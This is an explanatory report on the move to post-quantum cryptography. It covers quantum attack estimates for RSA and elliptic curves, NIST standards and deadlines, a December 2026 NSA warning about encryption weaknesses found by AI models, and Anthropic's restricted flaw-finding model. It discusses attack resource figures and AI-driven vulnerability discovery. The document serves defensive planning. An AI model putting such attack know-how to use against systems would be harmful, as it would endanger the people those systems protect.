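An owner who expects a quantum computer that can break its encryption in 6 years, and who has secrets that must last 10 years, should have finished replacing that encryption 4 years ago. Even if the owner replaced it today, a record sent yesterday would still be exposed for the last 4 of its 10 years, because the owner can't re-encrypt a copy that an enemy already holds.

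Signatures mostly don't have this problem. A forger needs a working quantum computer at the time, so *x* is zero and the defenders in the first row finish with a year to spare. But if they finish late, the harm could be worse. The network company Cloudflare (2026) points out that an attacker who can forge signatures could send malicious software through any automatic update system that still trusts the old keys.

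### The falling estimates

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make errors so often that designers have to combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of the size of machine needed to break RSA therefore depend on how efficient the algorithm and error correction are. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated 20 million physical qubits. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) reduced the estimate to less than one million without assuming better hardware.

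The reduction has three main sources. Gidney, who works at Google, used a method that does most of the arithmetic approximately, so the running total takes 33 qubits instead of more than 2,000. He also packed idle logical qubits more tightly, at 430 physical qubits each instead of 1,352. At the looser packing, the 1,280 logical qubits that are idle for most of the calculation would alone take up 1.7 million physical qubits. Finally, he shrank the part of the machine that prepares the special states needed for the hardest operations. The smaller machine would need about five days for the attack instead of eight hours.

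Several lower estimates followed in 2026, most of them for different hardware. The start-up Iceberg Quantum proposed a design called Pinnacle, according to The Quantum Insider's *Why 2026 Matters for Quantum Security* (2026). In March, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated the resources needed to break the elliptic curves behind Bitcoin. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked at machines that use single atoms as qubits and move them with lasers. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gave an estimate for a type of qubit that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error.

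| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | superconducting, flat grid |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | the same |
| Pinnacle, from The Quantum Insider | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | nearly a month | superconducting, each qubit linked to ten others |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | about 20 minutes | superconducting, flat grid |
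| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | 97 days | movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | about 26,000 | about 10 days | movable atoms |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | cat qubits |

A machine with the 10,000 qubits in the title of Cain and colleagues' paper would be very slow. Their run times for elliptic curves range from ten days to about a hundred times that, so the smallest machine would probably need years to break one key. Low qubit counts also aren't new. A 2021 paper cited in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* described a way to factor a 2,048-bit number in 177 days with 13,436 qubits and a special quantum memory. Gidney's reduction from 20 million qubits to one million is therefore the firmest evidence of progress, because both of his estimates assume the same hardware. He wrote that he saw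 no way to cut the number by another factor of ten on that hardware.

Google announced on 25 March 2026 that it would finish its migration by 2029, according to PYMNTS's *Google Says Q-Day Coming, Migration Deadline Now 2029* (2026). "Q-Day" is the industry's name for the day when a quantum computer can break current encryption. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* cited progress in hardware, error correction and factoring estimates. The digital-rights group EFF attributed the deadline to the two March papers, although they appeared some days after the announcement. Google's researchers led one of them, so the company presumably already knew that result. Cloudflare then set itself the same deadline.

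### How far away the machine is

Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits, and a chip of that kind would need almost ten thousand times as many to match Gidney's estimate. Atom machines are closer to the size they would need. Researchers have run error-corrected calculations on up to 500 atoms, about a fiftieth of the 26,000 that Cain and colleagues estimate are needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography and a two-hundredth of the 102,000 for RSA. Another group has held more than 6,000 atoms in place but did not calculate with them. Cain and colleagues, most of whom work for Oratomic, a company with an interest in atom machines, accept that combining these advances in one machine will take substantial engineering. They also assume that the machine checks for errors every thousandth of a second, several times faster than a recent experiment managed.

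Sceptics can point to decades of missed predictions, and Valsorda recalls the old joke that quantum computers have been ten years away for thirty years. Critics also point out that the machines have factored only tiny numbers, but this argument is weaker than it sounds. Once a machine can correct its own errors well enough to factor a small number reliably, most of the hard work towards factoring a large one is done. The physicist Scott Aaronson compared asking when someone would factor 35 with asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion.

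A better objection is that the lowest estimates reduce the number of qubits by requiring more connections between them. Pinnacle needs ten connections for each qubit, while Google's chips have four, and Babbush and colleagues think a half-million-qubit machine with four might well be easier to build. Cloudflare concedes that nobody has yet shown that any design can scale up. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, from November 2026, still describes present machines as far too small.

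But a sceptic can accept all this and still want to start now. Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports official deadlines of 2030 and 2035 because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." Valsorda asks decision-makers whether they are sure that there will be no such machine in 2030. That is the right question for someone protecting state secrets, but it would justify almost any expense if nobody also considered the drawbacks of hurrying. Most organisations should base the decision on how long their own replacement will take and how much damage finishing late would do.

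Defenders may also get little warning before a quantum computer can break the encryption in use. Babbush and colleagues argue that progress comes in jumps, as engineers remove one obstacle after another, and that a machine that breaks a 32-bit elliptic-curve key might be followed very quickly by one that breaks a 256-bit key. They would read a public 32-bit demonstration as a sign that the migration may already have failed, although some people propose tracking progress by watching for quantum computers to break very small keys and then slightly larger ones. The leading builders may also stop publishing. Aaronson has drawn a parallel with nuclear fission research, which disappeared from the open literature around 1940.

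Babbush and colleagues published the computing resources their attack would need but kept the circuits (the detailed instructions for the machine) secret, on the model of coordinated disclosure. To show that the circuits exist, they released a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that lets outsiders check the claim without seeing the circuits. Valsorda called this "a bit goofy", since others would surely rediscover and improve the circuits before anyone had a machine to run them on. He is probably right that the secrecy will gain defenders little time. The published resource figures were more useful to them than the secrecy, and several moved their deadlines earlier.

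### The search for a replacement

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for post-quantum cryptography, encryption and signature methods that run on today's computers but should also resist attacks by quantum computers. Groups from 25 countries submitted 82 algorithms, and cryptographers around the world tried to break them. The process took eight years, according to Infobae's *Qué es la criptografía poscuántica* (2026). In August 2024 NIST published three standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

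ML-KEM and ML-DSA hide a secret in a large set of equations that contain small random errors. School algebra could solve the equations without the errors, but nobody knows a quick way to solve them with the errors, on either a classical or a quantum computer. Nobody has proved that a quick way is impossible, and in March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM because it uses different mathematics.

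Two of the competition's candidates show the danger of moving too early. Rainbow, a signature method, had reached the final round when Ward Beullens of IBM showed in February 2022 that he could recover a key for its weakest version in a weekend on a laptop. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven broke its weakest version in about an hour on a single processor core. A company that had relied on SIKE alone to guard against a quantum threat that might matter in the 2030s would have been exposed to attacks from ordinary computers in 2022.

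The usual protection is hybrid encryption, in which two computers run an old and a new key exchange together and mix the results into one secret key. An attacker has to break both exchanges. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on live browser connections in 2019, always alongside a conventional exchange, so those connections stayed protected when SIKE was later broken. NIST compares hybrid encryption to two padlocks on one door, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* notes that the hybrid approach needs more computing power, and NIST regards it as a temporary measure because the added complexity can create security problems.

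Hybrids add little overhead to key exchange and are now the norm for it on the web. Valsorda supports them there but opposes them for signatures. Developers would have to agree on how to handle combined keys, and one draft standard lists 18 types. He thinks the time would be better used installing ML-DSA. His own file-encryption tool got post-quantum support late partly because it waited for a hybrid standard, and a standards group took almost two years to settle on a label for one. He also has more confidence in the new algorithms than he did two years ago. If somebody broke ML-DSA on an ordinary computer, though, those who had followed his advice would have no second algorithm protecting their signatures.

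The longer-term answer is what NIST calls crypto agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without disrupting the systems that use it. Google has invested in this since 2016. A well-designed system needs only a configuration change to switch algorithms, but many older systems have the algorithm written into the code or even the chip. Agility would also help with other problems, including the undisclosed weaknesses in encryption that were the subject of a warning in December 2026.

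### The official deadlines

In a May 2022 memorandum, issued before there were any standards, President Biden set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk from federal systems as feasible by 2035. President Trump's Executive Order 14412 of 22 June 2026 shortened the schedule for the government's most sensitive systems, which must use post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Two days later, the White House budget office gave agencies 120 days to write migration plans and told them to start by replacing or shutting down any system that could not be upgraded, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*.

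NIST published its final transition report on 27 October 2026. NIST will "deprecate" RSA, elliptic curves and related methods after 2030 and "disallow" them after 2035. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* explains that owners may still use a deprecated method if they accept the risk, but may not use a disallowed method for the specified purpose. The rules bind federal agencies, though many companies follow NIST's standards. The NSA sets separate rules for national security systems and requires new ones to be quantum-safe from January 2027.

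Britain and the European Union published their schedules in 2025. Both are guidance for most organisations and have no general penalty attached.

| | First stage | Most important systems | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Plans in 2026, inventories in 2026 and 2027 | Key exchange by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Find vulnerable systems and plan by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
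| European Union | Member states begin by end of 2026 | High-risk uses by end of 2030 | Medium-risk uses by end of 2035, low-risk ones as far as feasible |
| Google and Cloudflare | Already under way | 2029 | 2029 |

The three governments set similar end dates, and their schedules differ most on when to start. An organisation that follows the British schedule could spend until 2028 finding out what encryption it uses, which leaves three years to replace it in its most important systems.

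NIST reports that past changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years from the standard to full use. Counting from August 2024, the same pace would mean finishing between 2034 and 2044, so 2035 is near the early end of that range. NIST says that the new deadlines "leave little margin". Google's schedule is less abrupt than it looks, because the company will have been preparing for 13 years by 2029.

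In FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late" because attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Mosca's inequality supports her view for long-lived secrets. If an agency switches its key exchange on the last permitted day of 2030 and a machine arrives at the end of 2032, a record sent that day that must stay secret for ten years could be readable for eight of them. The same deadline would be early enough for a system whose secrets expire within a year.

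### What has moved

Web browsing has moved to post-quantum encryption fastest. Cloudflare turned on post-quantum key exchange for the sites it serves in 2022. More than 65 percent of the human traffic reaching its network used it by April 2026, and more than two-thirds did by June (Goldberg and Voci, 2026, *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*). Cloudflare says it handles about a quarter of internet traffic, so this is a large sample. But these figures cover only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare, and the connection from Cloudflare to the site's own server may still use older encryption.

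Most web users got post-quantum encryption without doing anything, because a few companies make the popular browsers and update them automatically, and a few large networks handle traffic for many websites. Web engineers also agreed on a single hybrid method, which mattered as much as the quality of the algorithm. Goldberg and Voci contrast this with IPsec, a system companies use to link their offices, where vendors shipped incompatible methods that delayed the change by years.

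The adoption figure still overstates the protection, because a server that supports the new method but also accepts the old one may let an attacker who interferes with the connection push both sides back to the old one. Goldberg and Voci complain that the executive order tells agencies to "transition" without defining the word, so an agency could claim success with the old method still switched on. After an attack called POODLE exposed a flaw in an obsolete web protocol in 2014, servers took years to turn the protocol off.

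### What has not

The move to quantum-resistant signatures has barely begun, partly because they are larger. A signature in the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for RSA with a 3,072-bit key, according to NIST slides (Regenscheid, 2026). The extra size is tolerable for a software update but a serious problem for GPS satellites and for cars that exchange short radio messages. It also affects websites, which send several signatures at the start of each connection.

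Cloudflare and Google's Chrome team are working on a way to avoid this problem on the web, called Merkle Tree Certificates. The issuer signs a large batch of website certificates once, and each site then sends a short proof that its certificate belongs to the batch. Doubling the batch adds only one 32-byte fingerprint to the proof, so a batch of a million certificates needs 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. Cloudflare plans to support the method for visitors by mid-2027.

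The other reason is that more parties have to act. A key exchange can be changed by updating only the two computers involved, but a new kind of web signature requires changes by certificate issuers, operators of the public logs that record certificates, browser makers and server operators. Cloudflare expects this to take years, and afterward owners will still have to change passwords and access codes that passed through the older system.

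Until 2026 it was reasonable to leave signatures for later. Valsorda had drafted an article recommending that the time be used to redesign protocols around larger signatures, but he dropped the article after the March papers. Google and Cloudflare now put signatures first, partly because they have already done much of the work on key exchange. Waiting still has a benefit. NIST moved nine more signature candidates to a third round of evaluation in May 2026, and one of them may suit constrained devices better, so those who install ML-DSA now may have to change again.

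Hardware is further behind. According to Goldberg and Voci's summary, CISA lists browsers, cloud platforms and messaging software as widely available in post-quantum form, while routers, firewalls, email servers, databases and the security modules that store an organisation's most valuable keys are still in transition. Valsorda knew of no progress on post-quantum versions of the keys that chip makers such as Intel and AMD build into processors so that outsiders can verify what software is running, and he has stopped relying on that feature. Some devices can never update the code that checks their software's signatures. NIST wants makers to build post-quantum checks into such devices from the start if they will be used for many years, so a car or power-station controller designed today needs them.

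Many organisations do not know where they use the old methods. The Government Accountability Office found that none of 24 large federal agencies had fully dealt with inventories, funding estimates and testing, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. GAO published that finding in October 2026 but had completed the audit by September 2025, so the agencies may have improved since the June order. Goldberg and Voci warn against waiting for a complete inventory, because it could take a whole purchasing cycle and be out of date when finished. They would start with the systems whose failure would do the most harm and send internal traffic through connections that already have post-quantum protection. Cloudflare sells such connections, but the advice is sound for harvested data, since traffic on the public internet is easiest to record.

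Some property may be impossible to protect. Bitcoin owners prove ownership with elliptic-curve signatures, and about 1.7 million bitcoins, nearly 9 percent of the total, are in an early type of address that reveals the public key. Owners who still have their private keys can move their coins once Bitcoin adopts a post-quantum signature. But many of these coins have not moved for years, and some of the owners have lost their keys or died. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million coins are both dormant and vulnerable. Bitcoin's users could agree to make those coins unspendable, which would take property from anyone who still had a key, or leave them for whoever builds the first quantum computer that can break the signatures. The researchers recommend that users make the coins unspendable and that governments pass laws to regulate their recovery in case the users cannot agree.

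## The December 2026 warning about undisclosed weaknesses in encryption

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, partly because AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in encryption now in use. Anyone planning to replace their encryption could already judge how much to hurry from published estimates for quantum computers, but the NSA did not explain this second reason. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Some news reports conflated the two announcements, which concern different discoveries.

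### Rumours, then four papers

Anthropic showed its results to several academic cryptographers on 16 November and also gave drafts to the US government. Some of the cryptographers belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 researchers who advise on how to disclose newly found weaknesses. The members serve in a personal capacity, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

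The news first came out as hints. On Friday 27 November, Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming and would not endanger systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). On Sunday, Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, posted a link to the review group's website. The post had 1.9 million views by midday, and Weis had to explain that it was not an announcement. Anthropic released four papers on Monday evening.

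Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, took it on himself that Monday to tell owners of Bitcoin and Ethereum that the result did not affect them. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he asked the next day why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". He had a point, because Anthropic had tested the method and found that it could not threaten widely used systems. Anthropic could have announced this days earlier without helping any attacker.

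### What the lattice result does

A lattice is a grid of points in many dimensions. Breaking ML-KEM or ML-DSA means finding a particular grid point near a given position, which is very hard in hundreds of dimensions. To keep keys small, the designers built their lattices from blocks with a repeating internal pattern, which cryptographers call structure. Each block has size 256, and the stronger versions of the standards use more such blocks. Unstructured lattices lack the pattern, so they are less efficient but may have fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit.

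An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time for a fixed number of blocks as roughly *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, where *n* is the block size. An attack that takes 2<sup>*b*</sup> operations leaves *b* bits of security. Under the new attack, *b* grows with the square of log *n*. Doubling the block size from 256 to 512 raises the base-2 logarithm from 8 to 9 and its square from 64 to 81, so *b* rises by only about 27 percent. Under the earlier attacks, the same change would roughly double *b*.

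That formula describes how the required computation grows but leaves out constants, which are enormous here. For the smallest versions of both standards, the review group estimated that the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. The best earlier attacks need far less computation and are already infeasible. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the same figure as a number of qubits, but the group's estimate counts operations.

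The new algorithm also needs a quantum computer. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and its other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. The company still said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run.

Mert Mumtaz, who runs the cryptocurrency company Helius, called the release a "nothingburger". That fairly describes today's risk, but some equipment will use these standards for decades, and an independent researcher who reviewed the findings before their release told NPR that they were theoretically surprising. The review group expects somebody to improve the attack soon. It is unclear whether an improvement will make the attack easier at the sizes people use, and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the group, thinks the gap remains very large.

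### Why cryptographers still advised migrating

The review group recommended continuing the move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA because the alternative is to stay on RSA and elliptic curves. Gidney's design for breaking RSA needs under a million qubits, while no conceivable machine could perform 2<sup>1000</sup> operations. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California San Diego made the same comparison, according to The Free Press Journal.

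The group did add some advice for those who migrate:

- Choose the highest security level that each application can support. The cost of the new attack rises with the number of blocks, so this helps against it in particular.
- Use hybrids that combine methods based on different mathematics.
- Design systems so that their owners can replace one method quickly.

It also urged NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key methods, including less efficient ones. NIST (2026) replied on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards, and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, left its schedule unchanged, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*.

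Finally, the group asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack as well as which did not, and how much effort they spent on each. Christopher Peikert, another member, had asked for this in an article on 20 November. A strong model's failure to break a system is evidence that the system is sound, but currently only the company that ran the test has that evidence.

### The second discovery

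In its 2 December announcement, the NSA referred to "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", which AI companies had disclosed to the government. It called these, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". On 1 October, the NSA had still justified its migration measures by the quantum threat. The agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*).

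On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director jointly stated that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. The two messages are compatible, but they leave open the possibility of a weakness that threatens a few systems now, or many systems years from now. Technology companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call for faster migration.

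Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether the government's warning referred to Anthropic's lattice papers. A US official told The Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery (reprinted in Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed this in a joint statement, saying the government's announcement referred to weaknesses their researchers had separately found "in recent months" while testing unreleased models.

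| | Lattice result | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| Made public | 30 November, with full papers | 2 and 5 December, without details |
| Affects | The mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Unnamed cryptography that protects the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Needs a quantum computer | Yes | Not public |
| Threat today | None in practice | Not "an immediate threat to the public", according to the companies |
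| Outside review | CIRG and other cryptographers | US government; no published review |

Nobody has said publicly which algorithms the undisclosed weaknesses affect, how much effort an attack would take, whether the two companies found the same weakness, or whether anyone else has found it. The public therefore cannot yet check the assurances. On 30 November, before either announcement, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing from both companies and several agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

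The companies say the weaknesses lie in mathematics rather than in a faulty program, and they recommend moving to NIST's post-quantum standards. Those standards replace public-key methods, so the weaknesses are most likely in RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography and related methods. A weakness in symmetric encryption would need a different remedy.

Nic Carter, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, had suggested that either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack RSA or elliptic curves, or the NSA was worried about lattices, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). The companies' statement rules out the second explanation but doesn't establish the first, because a better quantum attack on the old methods would also fit. A paper of 23 November had already described using AI to make the quantum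 attack on RSA more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

The NSA's technical advice gives few clues about which algorithm is weak. It told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but national security systems are already not supposed to use any of them. It also suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. That would be odd advice if the agency thought RSA was broken, but it would also leave its old advice unchanged if it wanted to hide which algorithm was weak.

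Futurism nevertheless ran the story under the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, which goes well beyond what the NSA said.

### What defenders can do without the details

Drupal's users knew in May 2026 that a fix was coming but could not install it until the release. Owners of encrypted systems can already act, even without knowing what is wrong, because the replacement exists and the companies that know about the weaknesses say it is unaffected. Some of the work is small. A website owner can often turn on the new key exchange by changing a setting. Cloudflare now counts 73 percent of the human traffic on its network as post-quantum, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption*.

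The NSA's list for national security systems starts with an inventory, then prioritizes the signatures that devices check before accepting new built-in software. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that new equipment should have enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that operators should isolate and monitor anything they cannot fix immediately.

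Hybrid key exchange looks more valuable after these two announcements. The usual hybrid on the web combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM. If the undisclosed weakness turns out to be in elliptic curves, ML-KEM still protects the connection unless the attacker also has a lattice attack far better than Anthropic's.

Without the name of the algorithm, though, owners cannot choose what to fix first. Much software supports both RSA and elliptic curves. An owner who knew that only one of them was weak might switch to the other in days, while a full move to post-quantum signatures takes years. Owners also cannot work out how much time they have. Suppose a firm's records must stay secret for 3 years and its migration will take 5. If the old encryption holds for 10 years, the firm has 2 to spare. If the discovery cuts that to 6, some records will be exposed for 2 years. The firm cannot tell from the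 warning which case it is in.

Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but wanted "a measured approach" for most others, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Acting on a vague warning makes some financial sense. Jean-Francois Bobier of Boston Consulting Group estimates that migration costs 2.5 to 5 percent of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. Most large organisations would have to spend that money by 2035 anyway, so a false alarm would waste only the extra cost of hurrying. But an organisation that has no staff for the work and does not know where its encryption is would still find it hard to move quickly.

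The most informative signal so far is that OpenAI and Anthropic have moved the end of their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They know the details, and hurrying is expensive. Their date is a poor guide for a hospital, though, because they are unusually attractive targets and have modern software. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the companies had received information they could not yet make public, and told others, "Do not underestimate it." Cloudflare sells post-quantum connections, but its reputation would suffer badly if the alarm proved unfounded.

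### What attackers can learn from it

Intelligence agencies have been looking for weaknesses in RSA and elliptic curves for decades, so they learn little from hearing that these might be worth attacking. It is more useful for them to know that current AI models can find something, because a group deciding whether to spend a great deal of computing on the search no longer has to fear that there is nothing to find. They also learn from the statement of 5 December that the weaknesses are mathematical and unrelated to lattices, which helps them a little more.

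Anthropic's results from July suggest how short such a search could be. HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on it in 60 hours. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, this cut HAWK's key strength in half. Anthropic published its evidence, and HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme. Publishing was an easy choice because HAWK was only a candidate. Publishing a weakness in encryption that billions of people use would give attackers the method before most system owners could change anything.

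Attackers may also steal the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and added safeguards against using their models to develop such attacks. Those safeguards do not apply to developers elsewhere, and both companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

### Bitcoin on 3 December

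Bitcoin's price fell nearly 14 percent the day after the warning, and the total value of cryptocurrencies dropped below $2 trillion. The Korea Times attributes the fall to the technology companies' statement. Yi He, joint chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, said there was no immediate threat to Bitcoin or Ethereum, but her company earns money when people trade them. Kobeissi's assurance of 30 November had covered only the lattice result.

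The fall in Bitcoin's price is evidence only of what traders feared, since they had no more details than anyone else. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves, which are among the likeliest places for the weakness. If the weakness turns out to be in RSA alone, people who sold out of that fear lost money because the warning did not name RSA. But if it is in elliptic curves, naming them could have caused a steeper fall and would have shown attackers where to look. Naming only the harmless cases would not work either, because attackers could then infer from silence that a case was dangerous.

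### How long the secret can last

An embargo on a software flaw ends when the patch is ready, usually within months. Nobody can patch a weakness in mathematics, so an embargo on one would have to last until owners had replaced the encryption. The American deadlines for replacing it are the end of 2031 for the government's most important systems and 2035 for the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date for publishing their methods.

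If the chance of someone else finding the weakness were 12.7 percent a year, the rate Herr and colleagues measured for software flaws, the cumulative chance would reach about half by the end of 2031 and 70 percent by the end of 2035. Weaknesses in mathematics may be much harder to find than software flaws, since human researchers had missed these ones. But two companies have already found weaknesses within months of each other, possibly at the same time, and other laboratories' models are improving too. Philip Reiner, who runs the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that data adversaries have already stolen is "now on an even tighter clock". Migration cannot protect that data, so its security depends on when somebody else finds or steals the method.

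## Project Glasswing and early access for software defenders

On 7 April 2026, eight months before the encryption warning, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds flaws in programs and can build working attacks on them. Because of these abilities, the company withheld the model from everyone except about 50 organisations that make or maintain widely used software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. These partners were supposed to find and fix their worst flaws before anyone else had a model as strong.

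### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's testers used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software before the model's public release in February 2026. The later Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing it, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks.

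According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026, the company restricted the model because no company, Anthropic included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic said that if a similar model came out without such safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. These safeguards are hard to build because a maintainer and an attacker looking for the same flaw may type the same request.

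The launch partners were the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, and ten large companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. According to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's main page for the programme, over 40 more organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

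### One flaw from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source encryption library that developers build into routers, industrial controllers and many other devices, billions of them by Anthropic's account. On 26 March 2026, before the programme's launch, Mythos Preview found a flaw in the way wolfSSL checks the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have set up a fake bank site that a device would accept as the real one.

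Anthropic's own security team checked the finding and sent it the same day to wolfSSL's developers, who acknowledged it at once. The developers released a patch on 8 April, 13 days after the report, according to Anthropic's record of the flaw, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*. The public catalogue of software flaws listed it a day later (MITRE, *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification*, 2026). Anthropic withheld its technical analysis until 2 June, 55 days after the patch.

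wolfSSL says it fixes a reported flaw in 36 hours on average, so thirteen days was slow by its standards, but Mythos Preview had found more than one flaw. The model's findings led to eight entries in the public catalogue and a new release, 5.9.1, which closed 21 security issues in all, according to heise's *Security vulnerability*. wolfSSL was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with Opus and other models, none of which had found what Mythos Preview did.

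Nobody has measured the installation stage. Usually only a router's manufacturer can update its software, as with the NHS's MRI scanners. BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices* warns that older or unsupported devices may never get the fix, and advises their owners to isolate them from the internet. Meanwhile, from 8 April, attackers could compare the old and new code, as they did with Drupal.

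### Where the flaws piled up

By 22 May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its model had found 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4 percent) to be high or critical. If the rest held up equally well, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

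Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by then, and maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but that average can only cover flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slow ones.

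Companies that scanned their own code patched flaws faster because they did not have to wait for a volunteer to read an outside report. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks using a publicly available model.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with running totals for flaws of every severity in open-source software. The table compares the latest totals with those of 22 May, which the Linux developer greg k-h quoted at the time.

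| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

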